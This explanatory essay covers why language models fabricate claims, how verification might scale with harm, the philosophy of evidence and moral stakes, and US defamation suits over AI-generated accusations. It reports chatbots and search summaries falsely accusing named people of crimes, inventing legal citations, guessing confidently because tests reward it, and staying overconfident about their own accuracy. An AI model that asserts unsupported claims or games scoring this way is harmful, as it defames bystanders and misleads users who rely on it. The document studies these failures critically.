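# Harm-Tiered Verification of AI Output: Defamatory, Medical and Legal Claims

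## What it means to check AI output according to the harm an error would do

Harm-tiered verification means checking AI output more strictly where a false statement would do more damage. It is a response to a well-known defect of large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results), which produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. Most of these errors do little harm, but some injure a particular person.

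Google's AI summary, for instance, wrongly described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. He lost a concert over it and has sued, according to *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A medical equivalent would be a chatbot that answers a parent's question about a small child's fever with the adult dose. In law, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, mentions a Canadian child custody dispute in which a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. The court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all files.

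Each of these errors is a false claim. A claim is any statement of fact in AI output, true or false. A fabricated claim, commonly called a "hallucination", is a false claim that the model produced without support in any source.

### Why models fabricate

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. Neither stage teaches it to look facts up. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model predicts a plausible continuation and produces wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

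Some false output simply repeats mistakes in the training text. That is not the whole explanation, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that next-word training pushes a model towards errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a sorter. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half errors picked at random, and count a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts this pile badly must be giving noticeable probability to errors, which means that it will sometimes write them. Leaving out two correction terms, which are small in the cases that matter here, the result is:

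rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

Spelling follows patterns, so a model easily sorts good spelling from bad. But a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show in a simplified setting that the rate at which a model fabricates such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. (The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many the text left out altogether.) If a fifth of the birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the training text.

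It seems to follow that models are prone to errors about private individuals, although this is not part of the theorem. Most facts about an ordinary person appear in few documents or none, so a model asked about that person has little information to use.

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to scoring. Most of the popular tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time, was right 22% and wrong 26%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Connecting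 a model to a search engine helps, but the accusation against MacIsaac came from a search product, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the same scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search returns no clear answer.

Anthropic has also found some evidence of how a model comes to invent facts about people. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, that is on by default and leads the model to decline to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates a "known entity" feature that switches the circuit off. For a made-up name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed on and the model declined. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand, the model asserted, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same error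 can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. It may be most likely for people who are slightly known, such as those with a byline or a local business.

Other false claims combine true facts about different people. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an early 2026 memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes a summary from Microsoft's Bing that merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining their biographies with "however". *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot linked a retired journalist to crimes he had only reported on. Models can make such errors even when they can correctly state the facts that distinguish two people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions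 that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. With search turned off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Many errors came from models that answered correctly when the researchers asked about the deciding facts separately.

### Why good prose is no guide

Readers usually take clear, specific, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. That sign is worthless with language models because nearly all of their output is fluent, as Kim, Gal and colleagues observe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Unlike an answer that admits doubt, a confident error doesn't prompt the reader to check. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, uses the term "fluency illusion" for the authority that well-organised language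 lends to content that may not deserve it, and finds the problem worst among users who lack the expertise to spot mistakes.

People do not reliably learn to distrust an AI assistant that gives wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The researchers chose questions that people find hard and instructed some assistants to argue for wrong answers,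 so the figures are better evidence about persuasion than about everyday error. But a patient reading about a dose also gets no such feedback, or gets it too late.

### Verification and harm tiers

Verification means checking a claim against evidence from outside the model before someone relies on it. Asking the model whether it is sure does not qualify. According to lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, when a journalist pressed ChatGPT about an embezzlement accusation it had invented, it invented more details. Rewording the question corrects some confident errors, but the ones Kim and colleagues call "confabulations" persisted under every rewording they tried. A reader cannot tell in advance which kind of error they are facing, and only outside evidence will expose a confabulation.

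Blanchard and colleagues distinguish verification (doing the check) from skepticism (recognising that an answer may need a check) and reliance (acting on the answer). A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

A harm tier is a class of content that is defined by the damage an error would do and has its own standard of checking. For example, *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for veterinary medicine that splits an answer into single claims and scores each from 1 ("no clinical consequence") to 5 ("direct patient harm"). The score reflects what would happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, whether or not it is wrong. A drug dose scores high and the year of a cited study scores low. The system separately tests whether the cited excerpts support each claim. It then raises the harm scores of the unsupported claims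 to the power 2.426 and adds them up. The exponent was chosen so that level 5 carries half the total weight when all five levels are equally common. An unsupported claim at level 5 counts against an answer about fifty times as much as one at level 1.

VetScore ranks damage by severity. Tiers can also be based on who suffers the damage. An identifiable person is an individual, or in defamation law also a company, that can be singled out as the one an error injures. Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people who can't be singled out, as when a slightly wrong account of a historical event is repeated to millions of students. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the source of such harm "careless speech". They note that the law has long dealt with acute injuries to a person, which are the same whether a human or a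 machine wrote the words. They find hardly any law that covers the slow damage to science, education and public knowledge.

### Who gets hurt

In defamation, the victim is a third party who typically never saw the conversation. MacIsaac could not have checked the summary before others read it, and no on-screen warning was addressed to him. With medical advice, the victim is usually the user or someone in the user's care, and the user has seen the answer and could in principle check it with a pharmacist. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a filing deadline has also seen the answer and could in principle check it.

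When a lawyer submits a court filing in which AI has cited decisions that do not exist, the lawyer may well be penalized, but the client's case also suffers, and the court and the opposing side spend time searching for the decisions. Blanchard and colleagues report that one public database held 1,434 cases of AI-fabricated material in legal proceedings by mid-May 2026. The lawyer's training makes them the person best equipped to check the filing, and they have a professional duty to do so.

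### Four places to check

Checking can begin inside the model, where the developer is responsible for it. The developer can train the model to search before it answers, or to abstain (decline to answer) when it is not sure enough. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Errors fell in every model, but so did the number of right answers. This method filters answers rather than verifying them, because it uses no outside evidence. A model that consults a source before answering comes closer to verification.

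The deployer, the business that builds a product on the model, comes next. It knows what the product is for, which the developer often does not. It can restrict answers to documents it has vetted or have a person read the answers before release. Google is both the developer and the deployer of its search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts how a German court held Google liable for those summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

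The user can also check the output before publishing or acting on it. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a hypothetical reporter who asks an AI tool about a college football player and prints, without checking, an arrest that belongs to another player of the same name, an error that one phone call might have caught. Anyone who republishes a false claim may be liable for it, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers add that the record of prompts and outputs can be evidence of whether the user had reason to doubt the claim.

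The complaint comes last. The injured person has to find and report the error, and the developer or deployer then has to investigate and correct it. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary about MacIsaac no longer appears, but he had already lost the concert. Complaints can also fail. According to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), the American activist Robby Starbuck alleges that he notified Google several times over two years about false accusations from its chatbots, and a Delaware court has let his suit proceed.

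### Labels and disclaimers

Companies and legislators often offer labels and disclaimers alongside verification, but neither involves checking the output. A label shows that someone made or altered content with AI, whether or not the content is true. A disclaimer is a general warning that AI output may be wrong. One example, which Wachter and colleagues reproduce, is the notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts".

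General warnings might still help if they led readers to check for themselves, but there is little evidence that they do. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, which Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Across the studies in the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citations that make checking easier worked better, as did descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. None of the studies varied the type of content, so it is unknown whether people are naturally more careful with a medical or legal answer than with a restaurant recommendation.

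A disclaimer can still matter in court. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI and cited the company's warnings as one reason the user could not reasonably have taken a false accusation as fact.

### Three positions on who should check, and how strictly

That ruling also illustrates the strongest case for leaving verification to the user. The journalist had the real court document and established within about ninety minutes that ChatGPT's account of it was untrue. Users know what they want the answer for, and many want a rough draft or an idea and would gain nothing from a slower, more hesitant product. The argument is much weaker when the reader has nothing to compare the answer against, and leaving verification to the user does little to protect a third party, whose reputation then depends on a stranger's diligence.

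Wachter and colleagues instead want a legal duty on providers of language models to reduce careless speech of every kind. They think the main danger is subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications, rather than obvious fabrications, because experts and laypeople alike overlook them. A system that checked only for defamation and wrong dosages would miss most of these errors.

Supporters of tiers reply that checking takes effort and that some errors do more harm than others. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) objects that uniform checking wastes effort on claims that were already reliable. Assigning the tiers is difficult, however. A question about a fiddler is not sensitive, so a system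 that sorts by the topic of the question would have passed the MacIsaac summary. To catch it, the system would have to sort by the claims in the answer, as VetScore does. But VetScore works in one profession, where a vet can say what a wrong dose does. For scoring models in general, Kalai and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that penalties matched to real-world harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

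## How much checking a possible error deserves

Matching penalties to real-world harm is difficult because somebody has to quantify the harm. A short calculation from that figure gives one rule for when a model should answer and another for when somebody should check the answer.

### When to answer

Suppose that a right answer brings a benefit b, a wrong answer does damage c, and abstaining does neither. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. This beats abstaining, which is worth zero, only when:

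p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It is 50% when the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a right one, and 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit. It is zero when wrong answers have no penalty, as on most popular tests.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the test. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, since a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalties are:

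- for t = 0.75, 0.75/0.25 = 3 points
- for t = 0.9, 0.9/0.1 = 9 points
- for t = 0.99, 0.99/0.01 = 99 points

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds, and Kalai and colleagues use 3 in the 2026 paper. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches certainty. Requiring an assistant to be 99% sure before it calls a named man a criminal means treating a false accusation as 99 times as bad as a true statement is useful, and for some accusations even that may be too low.

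The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from predicting exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting. This is the same rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, a wrong one loses b + c and an abstention loses b, so the system should abstain when (1 − p) × (b + c) > b, which rearranges to p < c / (b + c).

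Abstaining can also do harm, so an assistant shouldn't automatically abstain more often on serious subjects. Someone who asks whether a symptom needs an ambulance, for example, may come to harm if the assistant doesn't answer. Suppose a correct answer does benefit b, a wrong answer does damage c, and abstaining does damage a. The assistant should then answer only if its confidence is above (c − a) / (b + c). With b = 1 and c = 9, this threshold is 90% if abstaining does no damage and 50% if a = 4.

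### When to check

A doubtful answer can also go to someone, or something, that checks it. Let H be the harm that a wrong claim does if it gets through, d the share of errors that the check catches, and k the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The check removes a share d of that, so it is worth its cost when:

(1 − p) × d × H > k

If a claim is 95% likely to be right and a $5 check catches 80% of errors, the check reduces the expected harm by 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of H, so it pays for itself when H is above $125. The table gives the figures for other models and prices, with d still at 80%.

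| Probability that the claim is right | Check costs $0.05 | Check costs $5 | Check costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1.25 | $125 | $2,500 |
| 99% | $6.25 | $625 | $12,500 |
| 99.9% | $62.50 | $6,250 | $125,000 |

A five-cent automated search is worth running on almost any claim that matters, so the objection that uniform checking wastes effort applies mainly to expensive checks. As models improve, fewer claims deserve an expensive check, but some still do. At 99.9% accuracy, a $100 review is still worthwhile for a claim that could do more than $125,000 of damage, as a false report that someone committed a sex offence easily could.

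Checking can also make a claim reliable enough to release. Suppose the threshold is 99% and a claim is 95% likely to be right, so the answering rule would withhold it. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of errors and passes every true claim. Out of 1,000 such claims, 950 true ones and 5 false ones would pass, so a claim that passes is 99.5% likely to be right. If the check caught only 80% of errors, 10 false claims would pass, and the likelihood would be 98.96%, just below the threshold.

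Real checks also reject some true claims. If the $5 check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each worth $20 to the user, these errors add 95 cents to the check's average cost and raise the break-even harm from $125 to about $149.

A bigger complication is that the deployer pays k, while much of H may fall on a stranger. A deployer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm has reason to buy the $5 check only when H exceeds $1,250. It will skip checks that are worthwhile for society when H is between $125 and $1,250. Market incentives alone will therefore produce too little checking wherever victims seldom discover the error or seldom win compensation, leaving a shortfall for liability law to correct.

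### When the model's confidence is wrong

Both rules need a value for p, and a model's own estimate may be far off. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers, with 0% confidence in each, would be perfectly calibrated. Under the answering rule, such a model would do no harm because it would never answer.

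An overconfident model can score worse under that rule than if it had never answered. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and no answer scores 0. A model that is 95% confident in each of a batch of answers should give them all, for an expected gain of half a point each. If only 70% are right, it instead loses an average of 2 points per answer (0.7 − 0.3 × 9).

Kalai and colleagues found overconfidence of this sort in February 2026, when they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring stated in each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point for errors, stating the scoring raised GPT-5's average from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still didn't abstain enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. These are no longer the newest models, but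 the experiment shows that telling a model the stakes doesn't make up for poor estimates of its own accuracy.

Miscalibrated confidence also distorts the checking rule. If a model reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time, a deployer using the $5 check will set the cut-off at $625 instead of $62.50. If the model is underconfident, the deployer will spend money on unnecessary checks.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about some kinds of claims. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99.9% of the time about capital cities and 60% of the time about private individuals. Using 95% for everything would then mean checking too few of the claims about private individuals, where an error can injure someone. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probability estimates contain errors,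 and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. That research used remote-sensing images and did not consider harm, but it supplies a second reason for tiers, which is that the same confidence score can mean different things in different classes.

Some methods use an external procedure to limit errors rather than relying on what the model says. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents one designed for cases like a hospital that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automated check. The guarantee covers only the errors that the check can detect.

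### Evidence and the cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science were debating the same trade-off well before Chow. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A manufacturer needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The usual statistical cut-offs also involve such a decision. Accepting results at the 5% level means tolerating a certain rate of false alarms, and there is no mathematical reason why 5% is the right rate.

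One objection is that scientists could report the probability and let others decide. An AI assistant could similarly attach "82% likely" to each claim and leave the threshold to the reader. Rudner replied that reporting 82% means accepting the hypothesis that 82% is the correct figure, so scientists still have to decide how much evidence is enough. This seems too quick as a general argument, since a reported probability can come with its own margin of error. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by changing the assumption about what form their results must take. Rudner's reply fits language models fairly well, though, because a reader who sees "82%" has to trust the figure, and an overconfident model's figure is wrong.

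Another objection is that the people who apply the science should worry about the consequences. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) attributes versions of it to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin. "Inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas answers that people act on what scientists say because scientists have authority, and that scientists take many of these risks where nobody else can see them.

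The main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied on its count of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got a different count each time. In 1990 seven of them couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took a majority vote, and the resulting count led the state of Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which leads to weak regulation and damage to public health, while one who calls them all cancerous will impose needless costs on industry. A regulator who sees only the final count can't correct for either habit.

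AI output contains similar hidden choices. Before a search summary states that a man has a conviction, the system has in effect picked one of several people with that name as the person in a court record. Readers can't see this ambiguity in the summary, so it is too late to ask them to weigh the risk. This supports having developers and deployers do some of the checking.

Douglas also points out that, with a given test, a stricter standard means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. The only way to reduce both is a better test, such as a study with more animals. That is expensive, since a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. The two rules differ in the same way, because raising a model's confidence threshold exchanges false claims for missing ones, while verification, like the larger study, adds evidence and can remove false claims while keeping the true ones.

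Inductive risk is a good argument for varying the standard of evidence with the harm an error would do. But harm is not itself evidence, so an accusation is no less likely to be true because it would ruin someone. Douglas's account also implies this, since values help to decide how much evidence is enough but not which way the evidence points. The argument doesn't give special weight to harm to named individuals. A missed warning about a dangerous drug is also a harmful error, even if nobody can say who will take the drug.

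### Beliefs about other people

Some philosophers go further and hold that people can wrong each other merely by what they believe. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) imagine a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who gets through a reception without drinking but has wine spilled on their sleeve. At home, their spouse smells it and concludes that they have relapsed. Given the history, the conclusion is reasonable, but it still hurts and seems to call for an apology. Apologizing for not asking first, or for letting the suspicion show, would be hollow if the spouse still believed it.

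Basu and Schroeder think that nobody owes an apology for a belief that meets every standard for knowledge except being true. If the spouse does owe one, the evidence for the belief must not have been enough. Yet the same evidence would often be enough for a belief about something morally neutral, so the moral stakes must have raised the standard. This is moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs.

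They also discuss a case from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, in which a member of an elite Washington club mistook John Hope Franklin, a Black fellow member, for one of the staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the odds favoured the guess. The case raises a problem for the answering rule, which depends only on p. Language models do something similar. A crime reporter's name appears next to crimes in thousands of articles, and Copilot accused the reporter on the basis of that association. Even if such patterns gave the right answer nearly every time, they would seem a poor basis for calling a particular person a criminal. A rule for the top tier might therefore require a source about that person, such as a court record, whatever the model's confidence. This goes beyond Basu and Schroeder's account of moral encroachment, which concerns the amount of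 evidence more than its kind.

Critics of this view object that people don't choose their beliefs and so can't wrong anyone by holding them, just as a tornado doesn't wrong the owner of a house it destroys. Basu and Schroeder reply that people have more control than this suggests, since they can decline to form a belief or demand more evidence for a conclusion they would rather avoid. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the view altogether, arguing that even if everything Basu and Schroeder say is correct, their account fails to capture crucial features of the intuitions behind the view. Basu's later paper, *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2020), separates the claim that morality affects justification from the claim that beliefs can wrong people because of their role in relationships, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

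We don't need to resolve most of this dispute for AI output, because publishing an accusation is an act, and hardly anyone doubts that acts can wrong people. Moral encroachment matters more for readers. If it is right, the organisers who read that MacIsaac was a sex offender needed better evidence than an AI summary before believing it, let alone cancelling the concert. But the theory doesn't include a measure of how much better, and it doesn't follow that the developer, rather than the reader, has to find the evidence.

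It is hard to put a figure on how much worse one error is than another when people disagree about the morality. In *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) model mathematically how someone weighs competing moral norms without knowing how much each should count. In their model, people who are as uncertain as possible about the morality often behave like people who don't care at all about the moral consequences. The same could happen with the answering rule. A developer who has no idea whether wrongly accusing someone is worse than withholding a true accusation might weight the two equally, which puts the threshold at 50%, the same as for a trivia quiz. To set a harm tier, somebody has to commit to a judgement that one error is worse.

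### Whether an identifiable victim should count for more

Special protection is easiest to justify for defamation. The victim never accepted any terms of use and gets no benefit from the answer. They usually can't correct the record, because the model may repeat the false claim to other users in private conversations.

One weakness of the answering rule is that it adds up b and c as if they belonged to the same person. That is roughly true of a user who takes a chance on a recipe, but in a defamation case the user gets the benefit and a stranger suffers the damage. Many philosophers doubt that one person's gain can simply make up for another's loss, a concern known as the separateness of persons. In *One by one*, Steuwer develops this concern into a theory that casts doubt on adding up benefits and harms across people and limits when it is acceptable. On such a view, many users' small gains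 in convenience might not justify ruining one bystander, even if the total were positive, and the threshold for accusations should be higher than c / (b + c).

But the argument depends more on consent and the chance to correct the error than on identifiability. A child whose parent follows a chatbot's advice about a dose hasn't consented, and neither has a client whose lawyer files invented cases. Someone who asks an assistant to write their biography is identifiable but well placed to spot the mistakes.

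There is also reason to distrust the instinct to put identified people first. According to Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, people think they have stronger obligations to rescue an identified victim than a statistical one, meaning someone who will be harmed but whose identity nobody yet knows. Societies therefore react to disasters and favour treatment over prevention, according to *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015). The publisher's description of the book gives the example of the 33 miners trapped underground in Chile in August 2010. Their rescue cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, although many more cost-effective safety measures had never been taken beforehand.

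A company deciding whether to check accusations before release doesn't know whom its model will defame next year, so those future victims are statistical, even though each false claim will name its victim. Correcting the summary about MacIsaac after he complained is like the mine rescue, and checking every claim that a named person committed a crime is like mine safety. The critics' argument therefore favors checking in advance over waiting for complaints. It also undermines the idea that an injury matters more because the victim has a name. A wrong dose in a general article about fever can injure a child whom the writer could never have identified, and that injury is just as bad as one to a named person.

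Diffuse harm is a harder problem because the total can be very large. If a slightly wrong account of a historical event does ten cents' worth of damage to each of 3 million students, the total is $300,000, more than the damage from many individual injuries. Anyone who accepts Steuwer's kind of limit may deny that thousands of trivial losses add up to something as bad as one ruined life, but that answer doesn't work when the harm is a small chance of something terrible. If bad medical advice reaches 3 million people and kills one in 100,000 of them, 30 people die, and each loses as much as any identified victim would.

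Whether each output is worth checking depends on how the error spreads. If all 3 million students read the same text, H is $300,000. The $5 check from the first example removes 4% of H, so it saves $12,000 on average. If each student gets a freshly written answer from a chatbot, the same check costs $5 per answer and saves less than half a cent. When the harm is this diffuse, it is better to spend the money on finding the error once and correcting the model or its sources.

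## Defamation suits in the United States over fabricated AI claims

When AI output damages someone's reputation, they usually have to sue the company for defamation to get compensation. A handful of people and businesses in the United States have done so since 2023. Courts have settled very little about AI output so far, but defamation rules are useful for thinking about harm tiers because they already vary with whom a statement accuses and what it accuses them of.

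### What a plaintiff has to prove

The elements of defamation differ a little from state to state. Judge Adams, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), gives five for Delaware:

- The statement was defamatory, which broadly means that it would damage the plaintiff's reputation.
- The defendant published it to a third party. One reader is enough, so a chatbot's private answer can count.
- It referred to the plaintiff.
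- The third party would have understood it as defamatory.
- It caused injury.

The statement must also be false, and the defendant must have been at fault. A private person generally has to prove negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. This rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and the proof has to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some people count as public figures only on the subjects they are known for, and have to prove actual malice only for statements about those subjects.

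Many states treat some accusations, typically of serious crimes, sexual misconduct or professional dishonesty, as defamation per se. The law presumes that such statements do damage, so the plaintiff can sue "without proof of tangible loss", in the words of the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Tennessee courts are an exception and require evidence of injury, although humiliation or emotional distress is enough.

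These rules only partly resemble harm tiers. A serious accusation makes damage easier to prove, but the required level of fault depends on the plaintiff's fame. Courts give famous people less protection, even though they may have more to lose, to leave room for criticism of public figures. A company that checked only as much as liability required would take less care over a senator than over the senator's neighbour, whatever the accusation.

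When the plaintiff is a private person, the negligence standard can make severity relevant again, since reasonable care usually depends on how much damage a mistake would do. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. His test is nearly the same as the checking rule (1 − p) × d × H > k. However, courts don't have to apply Hand's formula to defamation, and the one court that has ruled on an AI developer's negligence looked to the customs of the profession instead.

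### Four plaintiffs

In the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false claim that ChatGPT made about him. Walters, who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", was a spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, but Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl took about ninety minutes to establish that ChatGPT was wrong. On 19 May 2025 the court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. It found that the output was not defamatory in context, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters had suffered no damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*,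 the law professor Eric Goldman thought the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance for others.

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 outputs that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, of stalking a wife who never existed and of taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The last one contains the claim that he shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true.

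James Keene's case involves AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then, in exchange for a pardon, went undercover in prison to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, a story Apple TV dramatised as *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in May 2025 read that Keene was serving life without parole for murdering three women. The system may well have confused Keene with Hall.

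The fourth plaintiff is a company, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric, which noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company.

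### Whether a reader would take the output as fact

A statement can't defame anyone if no reasonable reader would take it as fact, as is usually the case with spoofs and obvious exaggeration. OpenAI persuaded the Georgia court that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl was such a statement because of what Riehl knew. He had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had seen repeated warnings about errors, and knew that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit he was asking about began. The court concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it. Haynes Boone notes that Riehl himself did not believe it at first.

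Google made a similar argument in Keene's case in January 2026, telling the court that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers on them, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). On 14 September, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois refused to dismiss the suit. His decision, quoted at length in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), contrasted Riehl, who had chosen to have a language model produce work for him, with someone who types a name into Google. That person "is seeking factual information, not AI work product", and may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

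Google also argued that users could easily have checked, because each overview linked to a Wikipedia article that did not contain the false statements. Durkin thought the links made matters worse. A summary with a citation appears to report what the source contains, so readers see no need to open the source. This complicates the finding that citations help people check AI answers, because citations may reassure readers who don't click on them.

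Neither Durkin nor Adams decided whether a disclaimer can defeat a defamation claim. At this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and neither complaint mentioned a disclaimer. Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says that no warning appeared. Adams wanted to know how prominent Google's warning was, how it was worded and whether people asking about Starbuck saw it. These questions will come up again once the parties have exchanged evidence. Goldman observes that if a standard warning is enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such suits.

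Courts have good reasons to resist that result. Walters lost on this point because of several facts about Riehl, including his experience and his copy of the original document, which most users lack. A court that asks what a reasonable reader would do could also consider what readers actually do, and a plaintiff could cite the study in which ChatGPT's standard warning made no difference to medical students. A developer that advertises its product as a reliable source of information is also poorly placed to argue that nobody should believe it.

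### Who saw it

Chatbots give their answers in private, so a person they defame may not know who has read what. Newspaper readers, by contrast, all get the same article, and a court can presume that somebody read it. Starbuck could point to his children and colleagues, a woman who asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person who believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. His complaint doesn't name the last two or say when they saw the claims.

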